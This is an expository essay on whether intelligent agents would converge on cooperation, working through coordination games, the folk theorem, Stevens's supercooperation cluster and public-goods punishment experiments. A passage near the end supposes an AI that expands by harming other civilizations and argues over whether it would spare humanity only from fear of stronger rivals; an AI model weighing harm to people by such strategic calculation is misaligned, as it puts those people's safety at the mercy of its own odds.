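# Supercooperation and Schelling points: would sufficiently intelligent agents converge on a shared cooperative convention?

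## Coordination, cooperation and what convergence would mean

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other parties choose. Much of it deals with parties who cannot negotiate or sign contracts and can rely only on reasoning about one another. Several writers have argued that if such parties were intelligent enough, this reasoning would lead them all to cooperate in the same way.

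In *Attractors in the Space of Mind Architectures and the Super Cooperation Cluster*, a conversation between Aneesh Mulye and Romeo Stevens, Stevens defines the supercooperation cluster as the largest group of minds or civilizations able to cooperate with one another, wherever and whenever it exists. He proposes that this cluster should be larger than any group of defectors, because defectors are always looking for the right moment to betray their own side. He concludes that an agent who sees that the cluster may exist should try to coordinate with it now.

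Standard game theory gives that conclusion partial support at best. In some situations, an agent does better by defecting whatever the others do. In others, several ways of acting would serve equally well, and reasoning alone does not determine which to choose. People often use "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. *Coordination / Cooperation*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives driving on the same side of the road as an easy case of coordination, because everybody gains from matching and nobody gains from deviating. Cooperation means acting for the joint gain even though each party could get more for itself by not doing so. Three small games show the difference precisely.

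### Two restaurants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together but cannot contact each other beforehand. There are two restaurants, and neither person prefers one to the other. A chooses a row and B chooses a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
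|---|---|---|
| **A: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both go to Luigi's, neither could do better by going elsewhere alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which each player's choice is a best reply to the choices of the others. Both going to Fabio's is also a Nash equilibrium. A and B have no conflict of interest, but they may still eat alone because nothing in the table favours one restaurant over the other. If each tosses a coin, they miss each other half the time.

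A private tip does not necessarily help. Suppose a friend tells A to go to Luigi's and separately tells B the same. Each now knows the plan, but A doesn't know whether B has heard it. Even if she finds out that he has, she doesn't know whether he knows that she has, and if he doesn't, he might go anywhere. Philosophers call a fact that each person knows "mutual knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, whatever they believe about the other students. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows the fact, and so on without end. If the friend had told A and B together, the plan would have become common knowledge. Civilizations that have never met can't be told a plan together, so any common knowledge between them would have to come from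 reasoning.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, studied the next game in 1950 by having a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The familiar story came a little later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent is cooperation with the other suspect, and confessing is defection. With payoffs where more is better:

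| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer to get 3 each. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. No Pareto improvement on 3, 3 is possible, because one player can get more only if the other gets 0.

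The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only his own payoffs. A better understanding of the other player would not change a player's answer if his choice has no bearing on the other's. This is awkward for anyone who expects intelligence to produce cooperation through mutual understanding. Some philosophers reply that two players who reason alike should not treat their choices as independent, and the dispute is still open.

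### The stag hunt

Two hunters can bring down a stag if they go together. Either can instead leave the other and catch a hare alone. The story comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, and it usually has payoffs like these:

| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here nobody gains by abandoning a partner who turns up. Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, and so is hunting hare separately. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both hunters prefer it to the other equilibrium, but it is also riskier. If B hunts stag with probability p, A expects 4p from the stag and gets 3 from the hare regardless, so A should hunt stag only if p is above 3/4. A hunter with no idea what the other will do, who puts the chance at one half, expects 2 from the stag and should hunt hare. Game theorists call the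 hare equilibrium risk-dominant because hare is the better choice at these even odds.

The stag hunt is riskier with more hunters. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the hunt succeeds only if ten other hunters all come, each deciding independently. Hunting the stag is then worth the risk only if each of them is at least about 97 per cent likely to come. With a hundred others, the figure is 99.7 per cent. Cooperation among civilizations might well succeed even if a few didn't take part, which would lower the required probability, but that assumption needs an argument.

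Seeing what the other player does helps a great deal in the stag hunt but not at all in a single prisoner's dilemma. If A visibly sets out after the stag, B gets 4 by joining and 3 by not joining, so B joins, and A can count on that. In the prisoner's dilemma, a second player who sees the first cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the second player defects. A first player who foresees this also defects. David Hume described this result two centuries before Flood and Dresher, using the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. They refuse to help each other, and both lose their harvests.

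It therefore matters which of these games advanced agents would be playing. An agent that learns most others will cooperate has a reason to join them in a stag hunt, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the others do.

### Conventions

People who face the two-restaurant problem every week settle into going to one place. The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on cases like this in his 1969 book *Convention*. He defines a convention as a regular way of acting in a recurring situation that meets five conditions, all of them common knowledge in the group. Everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there is an incompatible alternative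 that everyone would have preferred all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it. Driving on the right meets this last condition because driving on the left would have worked as well.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because each player would rather defect when the other cooperates. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, among others, think Lewis's definition is too narrow, and their accounts in effect drop the requirement that each agent prefer general conformity. A convention is then a regular way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, though a different one would also have worked. A cooperative convention among intelligent agents would have to be a convention in this wider sense.

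Lewis's last condition, that an alternative would have served as well, makes it hard to see how separate agents could converge on the convention by reasoning alone. Groups of people usually settle on a convention through precedent, which strangers in different parts of the universe don't share.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

Most real dealings happen more than once, and repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each round has a fixed probability of being followed by another, and both players use a rule called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Against this rule, a defector gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defecting is better only if the expected number of further rounds is less than one, which happens when the probability of continuing is below one half. Above one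 half, two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium and cooperate throughout.

The open end is essential. If both players know that the game lasts exactly a hundred rounds, they will defect in the hundredth, since nothing follows it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly ignore this reasoning until the last few rounds. Theorists have also shown that cooperation until near the end can be an equilibrium if a player thinks there is even a small chance that the other always copies his opponent's last move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it perhaps unfortunate that cooperation here comes from a deficiency of knowledge or ability instead of some additional capacity. The result does not support the view that perfect reasoners would cooperate because they reason perfectly.

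An open-ended game does not favour cooperation as such either. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since cooperating with a partner who will never return it only lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. The general result is called the folk theorem because many game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Under this theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game can produce, provided that each player gets more than he could secure against the others' opposition, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above.

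The range is wide. Abram Demski works through an unequal case in *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020). Alice cooperates in two rounds out of three, demands that Bob cooperate in all of them, and threatens never to cooperate again if he refuses. With the payoffs used here, Alice averages 3⅔ and Bob 2. Bob is exploited but still does better than the 1 he would get from permanent conflict. Alice could cut her cooperation to just over a third of the rounds before Bob had nothing to lose by refusing. At the other extreme, both players can hold each other to almost no cooperation by threatening to withdraw even that.

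Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure that agents settle on it. How well a strategy does depends on which others it meets. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won twice. But it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design.

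### Four claims in one

"Sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on a cooperative convention" runs together four claims, any of which could be false while another is true:

1. Agents reasoning separately would identify the same convention.
2. They would follow it.
3. It would fix how they divide the gains.
4. It would cover agents who are weaker than the rest, or very different from them.

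Even when two people only need to choose the same one of two equally good restaurants, reasoning may not tell them which to pick. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to build a theory that would always let rational players deduce which equilibrium to play, but in this game it has each player choose at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that breaking such a tie takes something beyond rational analysis alone, either from human psychology or from experience. People often break it by using focal points, which are options each person picks because they expect the others to find them obvious. It is an open question whether minds with nothing like human psychology would find the same options obvious.

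Agents could identify a convention perfectly and still not follow it. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma can see that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, yet each is still tempted to defect. An argument about what everyone would recognize as the cooperative answer therefore needs a further step to show that agents would act on it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which sets out Andrew Critch's related idea, concerns the verdict a very diverse population of intelligent beings would reach on a moral question if all were trying to give the same one. These are coordination games by construction, because the participants want to match. Agents can also be willing to cooperate without having identified a convention, as when every hunter is ready to go after a stag but there are several stags and no one knows which to pursue.

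Demski expects dividing the gains to be most of the difficulty. Alice and Bob may both be committed to cooperating but disagree about whether that means 3 each or 3⅔ and 2. If each enforces a different answer with grim trigger, they end up with 1 each, although either answer would have been better for both. The equal split looks like the obvious choice in a symmetrical payoff table, but parties with different resources and aims don't have one, and a commitment to cooperate doesn't settle what each should hand over.

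Under the folk theorem, a player is guaranteed only what he can secure against the others' opposition, and for a very weak agent that may be close to nothing. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, a forum contribution, proposes a way round this problem. It argues that every agent may one day face a stronger one, and so has reason to treat the weak well in order to be treated well by the strong. This works only if stronger agents really do reward such behaviour, and the weak cannot make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which discusses cooperation among agents across a multiverse, holds that asymmetries between the participants complicate such cooperation but do not prevent it.

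## Romeo Stevens's supercooperation cluster

Stevens came to the supercooperation cluster by borrowing from game theory while looking for a direction for human values. According to the EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute*, he founded the institute, a San Francisco non-profit that studies consciousness, with Andrés Gómez Emilsson and Mike Johnson in December 2018. The institute itself lists him among people who contributed in the past or still help occasionally.

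The main source for the idea is the 45-minute conversation between Mulye and Stevens. The transcript is undated and evidently machine-generated. It has "super Corporation cluster" for "supercooperation cluster" in several places, lists some remarks under the wrong speaker, and is missing important words. Any reconstruction of the argument therefore involves some guesswork.

### The problem he wanted to solve

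Stevens thinks people looking for a basis for their values usually start in one of two places. Some start from facts about physics and evolution and try to work out what they ought to do. They tend to end up as nihilists, because describing impersonal forces doesn't answer the question of how to live. Others start from a religion or a moral theory that has lasted for centuries. He thinks most religions become fixed on one view of the world, and that moral theories seem sound only until someone examines their foundations.

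Both speakers think popular ideas about evolution have made this worse. If people take evolution as a guide to conduct, it seems to follow that they should spread as widely as possible, which Stevens compares to turning yourself into cancer. Mulye says this reasoning confuses the cause of an intention with the intention itself. A friend's affection may exist because affection helped the friend's ancestors reproduce, but the friend isn't secretly trying to reproduce by being kind. People who miss this difference can no longer believe that anyone loves them.

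Mulye suggests a better role for evolution by comparing it to profit. A company has to make money to survive, but nobody would invest in one whose only plan was to be profitable. Similarly, the need to survive limits what agents can do but doesn't give them a goal. Stevens wants to supply that goal, because he thinks a list of things to avoid isn't enough. Someone who only avoids things heads off in arbitrary directions and, without a destination, can't judge which obstacles are worth crossing.

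He doesn't claim to prove that this aim is correct. He uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship while keeping it afloat at sea. Writing as romeostevensit, in *All of romeostevensit's Comments + Replies*, he says that some parts of the ship, like the watertight hull, feel more like facts, and others, like the steering wheel, feel more like values. He adds that he would rather accept circular reasoning than an endless chain of justifications. This may satisfy someone who already values cooperation and wants to see how it fits with their other beliefs. An agent that doesn't value cooperation needs a strategic reason to cooperate, and Stevens offers one too.

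### The argument in order

Mulye and Stevens move between biology, game theory and Buddhism, and they never set the strategic argument out in sequence. It can be put like this:

1. Observers who punish defectors can make defection unprofitable, and a small number of them can tip a whole group into cooperation.
2. Agents that understand cooperation better can cooperate with more kinds of partner in more circumstances. This understanding grows with intelligence, and cooperation recurs at every scale, from the cells of a body to civilizations.
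3. Among all possible advanced civilizations, the largest group of cooperators should exceed the largest group of defectors.
4. The cooperating group wants many different kinds of mind and has no wish to fill the universe with copies of one.
5. No agent ever knows its own situation well enough to be sure that now is the time to defect.
6. An agent that sees that the group may exist should therefore act as a member now, before any contact.

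Stevens extrapolates his claim about growing understanding from his own experience. He can cooperate with a wider range of people than he could when he was younger, expects his future self to do better still, and extends the trend to superintelligent civilizations. But understanding cooperation also helps an agent exploit it, as a good fraudster knows how people come to trust one another. Elsewhere Stevens, writing as romeostevensit, leaves open whether most powerful optimizers would end up in a small range of designs wherever they started, or could go on differing without limit. The argument for a single great cluster is much easier to make if they would end up alike.

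Stevens's claim about size is garbled in the transcript. The wording is that the largest cluster of cooperators "should be" the largest clusters of defectors. He may have said "beat", which would make it a claim about who wins a conflict, and a small group with better weapons can win one. He gives the cooperators the advantage because defectors are always waiting to betray their own side, which could be a reason for the cooperators' cluster to be larger or for it to win.

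The last step has to cover agents that may never meet, since Stevens says the group might exist in the future or even in another universe. He appeals to acausal trade, which *Acausal Trade* defines as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. Stevens says that once an agent realizes the group may exist, trying to coordinate with it is "the obvious thing to do".

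That phrase is the main basis for reading the cluster as a Schelling point, a term that does not appear in the transcript. It is a weak basis because an option can be obviously the best thing to do, like taking an umbrella when it's raining, or obviously what other people will choose, and a focal point requires the second. Stevens seems to mean that joining the largest group is plainly a good idea. For the group to be a focal point, agents would also need to expect one another to think of it and to have roughly the same idea of what joining involves.

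He comes closest to this when he talks about meeting the group. He says the test is whether a civilization has already figured out the "first contact protocols", which he compares to needing the key before you reach the gates. This gives an agent a reason to start cooperating early, because anyone can promise to cooperate when a stronger party arrives, but a long record of cooperating before anyone was watching is harder to fake. Stevens doesn't say what the protocols contain. A civilization might guess that it shouldn't attack strangers, but it would have much more trouble guessing how the group divides territory or energy among its members.

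### The lighthouse

Stevens doesn't think we need to know much about the group yet. He compares it to a lighthouse, which sailors use to work out their course rather than steering straight at it. If all goes well, it gets them far enough to see the next one. The supercooperation cluster is the best aim he can think of now, and he expects that pursuing it will reveal a better one. A bacterium couldn't have imagined what trillions of cells would do together as a human brain, and he supposes we are in a similar position with advanced civilizations.

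He connects this with the Buddhist idea of Buddha nature, which he describes as a direction that leads out of wherever you are, with no fixed end point. He compares a principle such as freedom or safety, when pursued to the exclusion of everything else, to a whirlpool that traps a ship. He wants to steer between the whirlpools, perhaps picking up something useful from each. Mulye praises the result as the most rigorous derivation of God and Heaven he has ever come across.

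The lighthouse comparison works well for a single ship, whose navigator loses little by following a rough bearing and correcting it later. It works less well for coordination, where being nearly right may be worth nothing. If two people plan to have dinner together but go to neighbouring restaurants, they still eat alone. Civilizations that each steer by their own lighthouse and keep revising their course may not arrive at the same protocols, even if each improves by its own standards.

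This problem would shrink if the group accepted anyone who was sincerely trying and taught newcomers the details. Acting as a member before contact would then require only modest things, such as not exploiting others and staying willing to learn, which an agent could do without guessing any convention precisely. However, agents would then learn the convention itself by communicating after contact, and independent reasoning would have contributed only the willingness to adopt it.

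### Never being sure that it is time to defect

Stevens compares defectors to players in a board game who help one another for a while, knowing they will eventually have to turn on their allies. Choosing when to do so is difficult, and outside a board game, an agent doesn't know how far along the game is and may be wrong about what kind of world it lives in. Stevens calls this indexical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world contains. Someone who wakes from a long sleep and doesn't know the date has a mild form of it. Stevens concludes that no agent will ever be certain enough to decide that the moment has come, so agents should never defect.

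This is partly right, because the backward reasoning that undoes cooperation in a game of exactly a hundred rounds can't start if the players don't know which round is last.

But an agent doesn't need certainty to act. Suppose that cooperating gives it 0, and that defecting gains it 10 if this is the final round and loses it 100 if there are more rounds, because the others retaliate. If p is the probability that this is the final round, defecting has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p). That is positive when p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should defect, since it expects to come out 4.5 ahead. The threshold depends on how much it would lose by being wrong:

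| Loss if more rounds follow | Defecting pays if the chance of a final round is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If the loss from defecting is small, even an agent that thinks the game will probably continue should defect, so uncertainty about whether it will continue is not enough to rule out defection. In Stevens's account, the loss comes from others who notice the defection and penalize it, which means that a defector loses nothing if nobody ever finds out.

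One possible reply is that the agent can't put a number on p. The transcript here has Stevens saying "9019 uncertainty", probably a mishearing of "Knightian uncertainty", which means uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. A cautious agent might then choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example above, the worst result of defecting is −100 and the worst result of cooperating is 0, so it should cooperate. But this rule can just as easily favor a first strike. If the other side might attack, costing a cooperator 200, and defecting now would prevent that, the worst result of cooperating is −200, compared with −100 for defecting, so the agent should defect.

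Knightian uncertainty is also contested. When romeostevensit asked about the case for rejecting it, the forum contributor Fabien Roger replied that it isn't useful for making decisions. Roger says people with well-calibrated probability estimates do better by treating a 1 per cent chance differently from a 10 per cent chance, even when others would call the events unquantifiable.

A better reply is that an AI that expands by harming everyone else would lose everything it has gained if it met one stronger opponent. The forum writer Ryo makes this argument in *All of Ryo's Comments + Replies* and *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, for a "super-coordination cluster" very like Stevens's. To be confident that no stronger opponent exists, the AI would have to know why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe about 13.8 billion years old. Ryo thinks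 leaving humanity a small protected region would be a minor sacrifice for protection against this risk.

The arithmetic supports Ryo's position if the numbers are right. If a civilization would lose 1 unit of value by sparing a weaker one and 1,000 by being punished for destroying it, sparing it is worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds one in a thousand. An unconvinced commenter on *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* tells a story about a lion that hears of dragons that kill lions, but sees only a big empty universe in which it is the mightiest thing. Some lions may believe in the dragons and spare the gazelles, but the others eat more and have more cubs, and the gazelles have no evidence with which to persuade them. Another objection in the discussion is that an agent that knew it was the strongest in the universe would have no reason to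 spare others as a precaution, and that agents who wrongly believed they were the strongest would behave the same way. Ryo grants that ignoring the alliance could be justified if intelligent life is rare and the expansion of the universe keeps civilizations apart.

The uncertainty argument also shares a difficulty with Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If huge stakes make one remote possibility count, they make others count too. Stevens says that experiments have found people who pay to punish cooperators, and a distant civilization might also punish them. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of meeting a powerful group that rewards past cooperation with 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of meeting one that penalizes it by the same amount. The expected value of cooperation is then 10, and an agent should cooperate if it gives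 up less than that by doing so. If the two chances are equal, the expected value is zero. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to expect that powerful cooperators are more common than powerful groups that punish cooperation, and the only one Stevens offers is the claim about size.

Stevens also uses uncertainty to argue against settling on a final goal. He asks us to imagine that someone had built a world that completely satisfied the values we held fifteen years ago. We might have been happy there, but we would look stunted to our present selves, because we would have missed everything we have learned to value since. He infers that a superintelligence should keep its options open, and he considers choosing a single thing to maximize a kind of defection.

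This is a reasonable case against making irreversible choices about one's own values, but such a choice isn't defection in the ordinary sense, because it needn't take anything from anyone else. Keeping one's options open also doesn't always favour cooperation. A civilization that seized its neighbours' resources might end up with more options than one that left them alone. And an agent with a fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has no reason to consider a change to that goal an improvement.

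### Why the group would want different kinds of mind

Stevens gives two reasons to think the cluster would value diversity. One is that different minds explore different things, so each can learn from the others what it would never have found alone. The other is that copies compete. He imagines a bad god who is pleased to have 100 million followers instead of 10 million and doesn't notice that the extra 90 million all need the same resources. Mulye adds that a species able to live only on planets exactly like Mercury would have no reason to fight humans over land.

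The learning argument applies only to civilizations in contact, which may gain a great deal from having thought differently if they exchange discoveries. So the prospect of learning can't be what motivates an agent to act as a member of a group it may never meet. The argument might have some force for an agent that cares about a variety of minds existing somewhere, but the agent would need to have that value already.

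The argument about copies depends on what it means for them to want the same thing. A thousand copies of someone who wants to own a particular house have a serious conflict, but if the original only wants the house to be preserved, the copies have no conflict and will probably cooperate very well. The same is true of copies of a machine that wants there to be more paperclips and doesn't care who makes them. They could fill a galaxy without any of them having a reason to betray another. This is a difficulty for Stevens, who compares such a machine to cancer and expects defectors to be bad at working together.

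Stevens's best example of cooperation is the human body, which he describes as a giant colony of supercooperators. But almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and biologists regard this as a large part of why they cooperate. Diversity also makes it harder to converge without communicating. Agents that think alike can guess what the others will do by asking what they would do themselves, but this becomes less reliable the more their minds differ. The Mercury species avoids conflict with humans because it has nothing to do with them, so their peace involves no cooperation.

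A diverse group is still possible, and trade is often more valuable between people who are good at different things. But these gains would have to outweigh the added difficulty of reaching an understanding, and neither speaker tries to show that they would.

### Who counts as a defector

Stevens expects the cluster to seek out the worst groups of defectors and put an end to them. He imagines it using its vast computing power for "hell-diving", where a hell is an arrangement of minds that is terrible for the minds inside it. The cluster would send in something like a compact self-copying probe, which would unfold in whatever way best cured that hell. He also suggests that our own world could be a simulation meant to discover such cures, for instance for unfriendly AIs.

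Ending hells and punishing defectors are different tasks, though. A population might be miserable because of how its members' minds work, even if no one has wronged anyone, while successful raiders might be very happy. Stevens's dislike of copies makes the distinction even less clear. A civilization of nearly identical minds that stayed inside its own borders would be the sort of thing he compares to cancer, even though it would have taken nothing from its neighbours.

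The group would therefore have to decide which strange minds to welcome and which to suppress. A commenter on the essay *acausal normalcy* proposes that the partners in this sort of cooperation are all those who honestly try to work out the shared norms and follow them, so anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement is automatically excluded. This works if all honest inquirers reach the same norms. If they reach different ones, each side will see the other as breaking the rules and may punish it, and both will believe they are enforcing cooperation.

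An enforcer can also do a lot of harm itself. Mulye and Stevens credit Rome's destruction of Carthage with ending human sacrifice there. The Romans also razed the city and sold the survivors into slavery, so an outside observer looking for the worst defectors might well have picked Rome. Ryo's alliance raises a milder form of the same worry. In the discussion of *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, Ryo suggests keeping weak civilizations in small protected islands while the alliance strengthens their AIs and merges them into its own effort to grow. Ryo wants members to monitor one another so that none dominates, but a civilization on one of the islands might reasonably feel dominated already.

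A narrower rule would penalize only those who harm unwilling outsiders. It would protect unusual minds that keep to themselves, and agents with very different values might agree on it more easily. But it would also permit a tyranny that tormented only its own subjects, which is the kind of hell Stevens wants the cluster to end. To intervene, the members would have to agree on what is bad for a mind, which becomes harder the more diverse they are.

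## Whether punishment makes cooperators outgrow defectors

A group can suppress defectors only if some members will punish them at a loss to themselves. Stevens calls such members super cooperators, and he thinks a small number of them can shift a whole network to cooperation. Economists have studied this kind of punishment mainly with the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to several players.

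### How a fine can tip a group

Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, she gets 20 + 24 = 44 and they get 24 each. Free-riding gains her 12 tokens whatever the others do. If all four keep their tokens for this reason, they end up with 20 each.

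Now suppose the other three see what she contributed, and each fines her 6 tokens with probability q. Her expected fine is 18q tokens, which exceeds the 12 she gains by free-riding when q is above 2/3. If q rises from 65 to 70 per cent, her expected fine rises from 11.7 to 12.6 tokens, and free-riding changes from a net gain to a net loss. A small increase in the number of punishers can therefore change what everyone else should do.

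In this example, though, about two-thirds of observers must be punishers. Heavier fines lower the threshold. If each punisher takes 30 tokens, the expected fine is 90q, and free-riding stops being profitable once q is above about 13 per cent. So a small minority can be enough, provided its members can impose heavy fines and reliably do so.

### What people do when they can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter had students in Zurich play this game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could assign them punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some players stayed in the same group of four throughout, while others were randomly regrouped every round. Nobody could track an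 individual's behaviour between rounds, so players had no reputation to protect.

Selfish players who expect everyone else to be selfish should ignore the option to punish. Punishing in the last round costs tokens and brings nothing back, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. The students behaved quite differently. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of them contributed nothing in the final round, whereas with punishment, 82.5 per cent of those in stable groups contributed all 20 tokens. In one group, everyone had stopped contributing by the end of the rounds without punishment, and everyone was contributing all their tokens by the end of the rounds with it.

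Punishment also made strangers more generous, but it did not lead them to a common standard. Players who changed groups every round contributed 58 per cent of their tokens on average when they could punish. In the final round their contributions ranged from nothing to everything, and only 14 per cent of them chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. Only the groups that stayed together settled on a single standard, which was to contribute everything, and civilizations that have never met are more like the strangers than like these groups.

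Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. An angry person will carry out a threat even when it brings no benefit, so potential free-riders find the threat credible. We can't assume that other kinds of mind would have anything like anger, and a mind without it would need some other reason to carry out a threat that would leave it worse off.

### When people punish contributors

The results from Zurich turned out not to hold everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together. Each token that a player spent on punishment took three from the target, and nobody learned who had fined them. These are some of the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

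| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but only about half as much when everyone could. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

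Whom people punished largely explains this. Players fined free-riders at fairly similar rates in every city. In some cities, they also fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Stevens calls people who punish this way super defectors, but has written that he had no citation for their existence. This experiment is good evidence that they exist.

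Revenge is one likely motive. A free-rider who receives an anonymous fine can guess that it came from a contributor, and can fine contributors in the next round. Over the whole sample, people who had received more punishment went on to impose more antisocial punishment. However, among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, this link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul, so revenge may not be the main explanation where the problem is worst. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some people may want to earn more than everyone else, or resent generous players for making them look bad. They also suggest that others may punish anyone who contributes more or less than the group usually does.

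Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak or people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The study had only one group of students per city, so it can't establish causation. But it suggests that punishment works best among people who already agree on what deserves it. If so, punishment would work well for maintaining a cooperative convention but poorly for establishing one among strangers.

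### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose a player pays 2 tokens to fine a free-rider 6, and the free-rider responds by contributing all 20 tokens in the next round. Every member then receives 8 tokens from that contribution, including those who didn't pay to punish, so each would rather contribute and let someone else do the punishing. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because people are free-riding on enforcement.

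Punishment also costs the group as a whole. That fine destroys 8 tokens, 2 from the punisher and 6 from the target, while a full contribution adds only 12 to the group's total. If it takes two fines to get one full contribution, the group ends up 4 tokens worse off. When experimenters added costly punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more but did not earn more on average, and those who earned the most tended not to punish.

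Punishers may gain a better reputation in return. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), which Stevens links, argues that people who benefit from being trustworthy lose less, on balance, by punishing wrongs that did not harm them. Suppose that attracting a good partner is worth 5, and that punishing a cheat brings a net loss of 2 for a trustworthy person and 8 for an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy person gains by punishing, so observers can reasonably treat punishment as evidence of trustworthiness.

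This could explain why selfish agents would punish at a loss to themselves, but only if others see the punishment and can then choose their partners. A civilization that punished a distant aggressor unseen would not attract partners this way. Punishment is also not always the best signal. Medical News Today reports that in the researchers' experiments, punishing was a strong sign of trustworthiness when people had no other way to show it, but a weaker one when they could pay to help someone instead. An agent that wants to be known as a cooperator might therefore do better to help victims than to punish defectors.

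Another solution is for cooperators to share the work of punishing defectors. Stevens also links *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, which Xiaojie Chen, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc published in the *New Journal of Physics* in 2014. In their model, every cooperator punishes with some probability, so nobody bears the burden permanently and no cooperator can always leave punishment to others. When players meet at random, this turns the public goods game into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection.

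The game with 20 tokens shows why there are two. Suppose groups of four form at random from a large population in which a share x contribute everything and the rest contribute nothing. Each contributor fines each free-rider in the group 6 tokens with probability p, at a cost of 2. A free-rider expects to lose 18px in fines, and a contributor expects to spend 6p(1 − x) imposing them. Contributing is better when 18px is greater than 12 + 6p(1 − x). The next table gives the share of contributors above which this holds, with a second column for a fine of 30 that costs the punisher 10.

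| Chance that a contributor punishes | Share needed, fine of 6 | Share needed, fine of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 35% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | never enough | 45% |
| 25% | never enough | 65% |

Contributors do better than free-riders above the threshold, and their share of the population should grow if people copy whoever is doing well. If a population starts below it, free-riders do better and cooperation disappears, even if the burden is divided fairly.

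### Whether a few punishers can flip a network

The thresholds in the table are much higher than the 13 per cent in the earlier example, even with the same fine of 30, because the table is based on people who stop contributing and punishing if free-riders earn more. In the earlier example, punishers kept punishing however much they lost by it. A small minority of punishers is enough only if they will punish at a loss, and such people tend to disappear when everyone copies whoever earns more.

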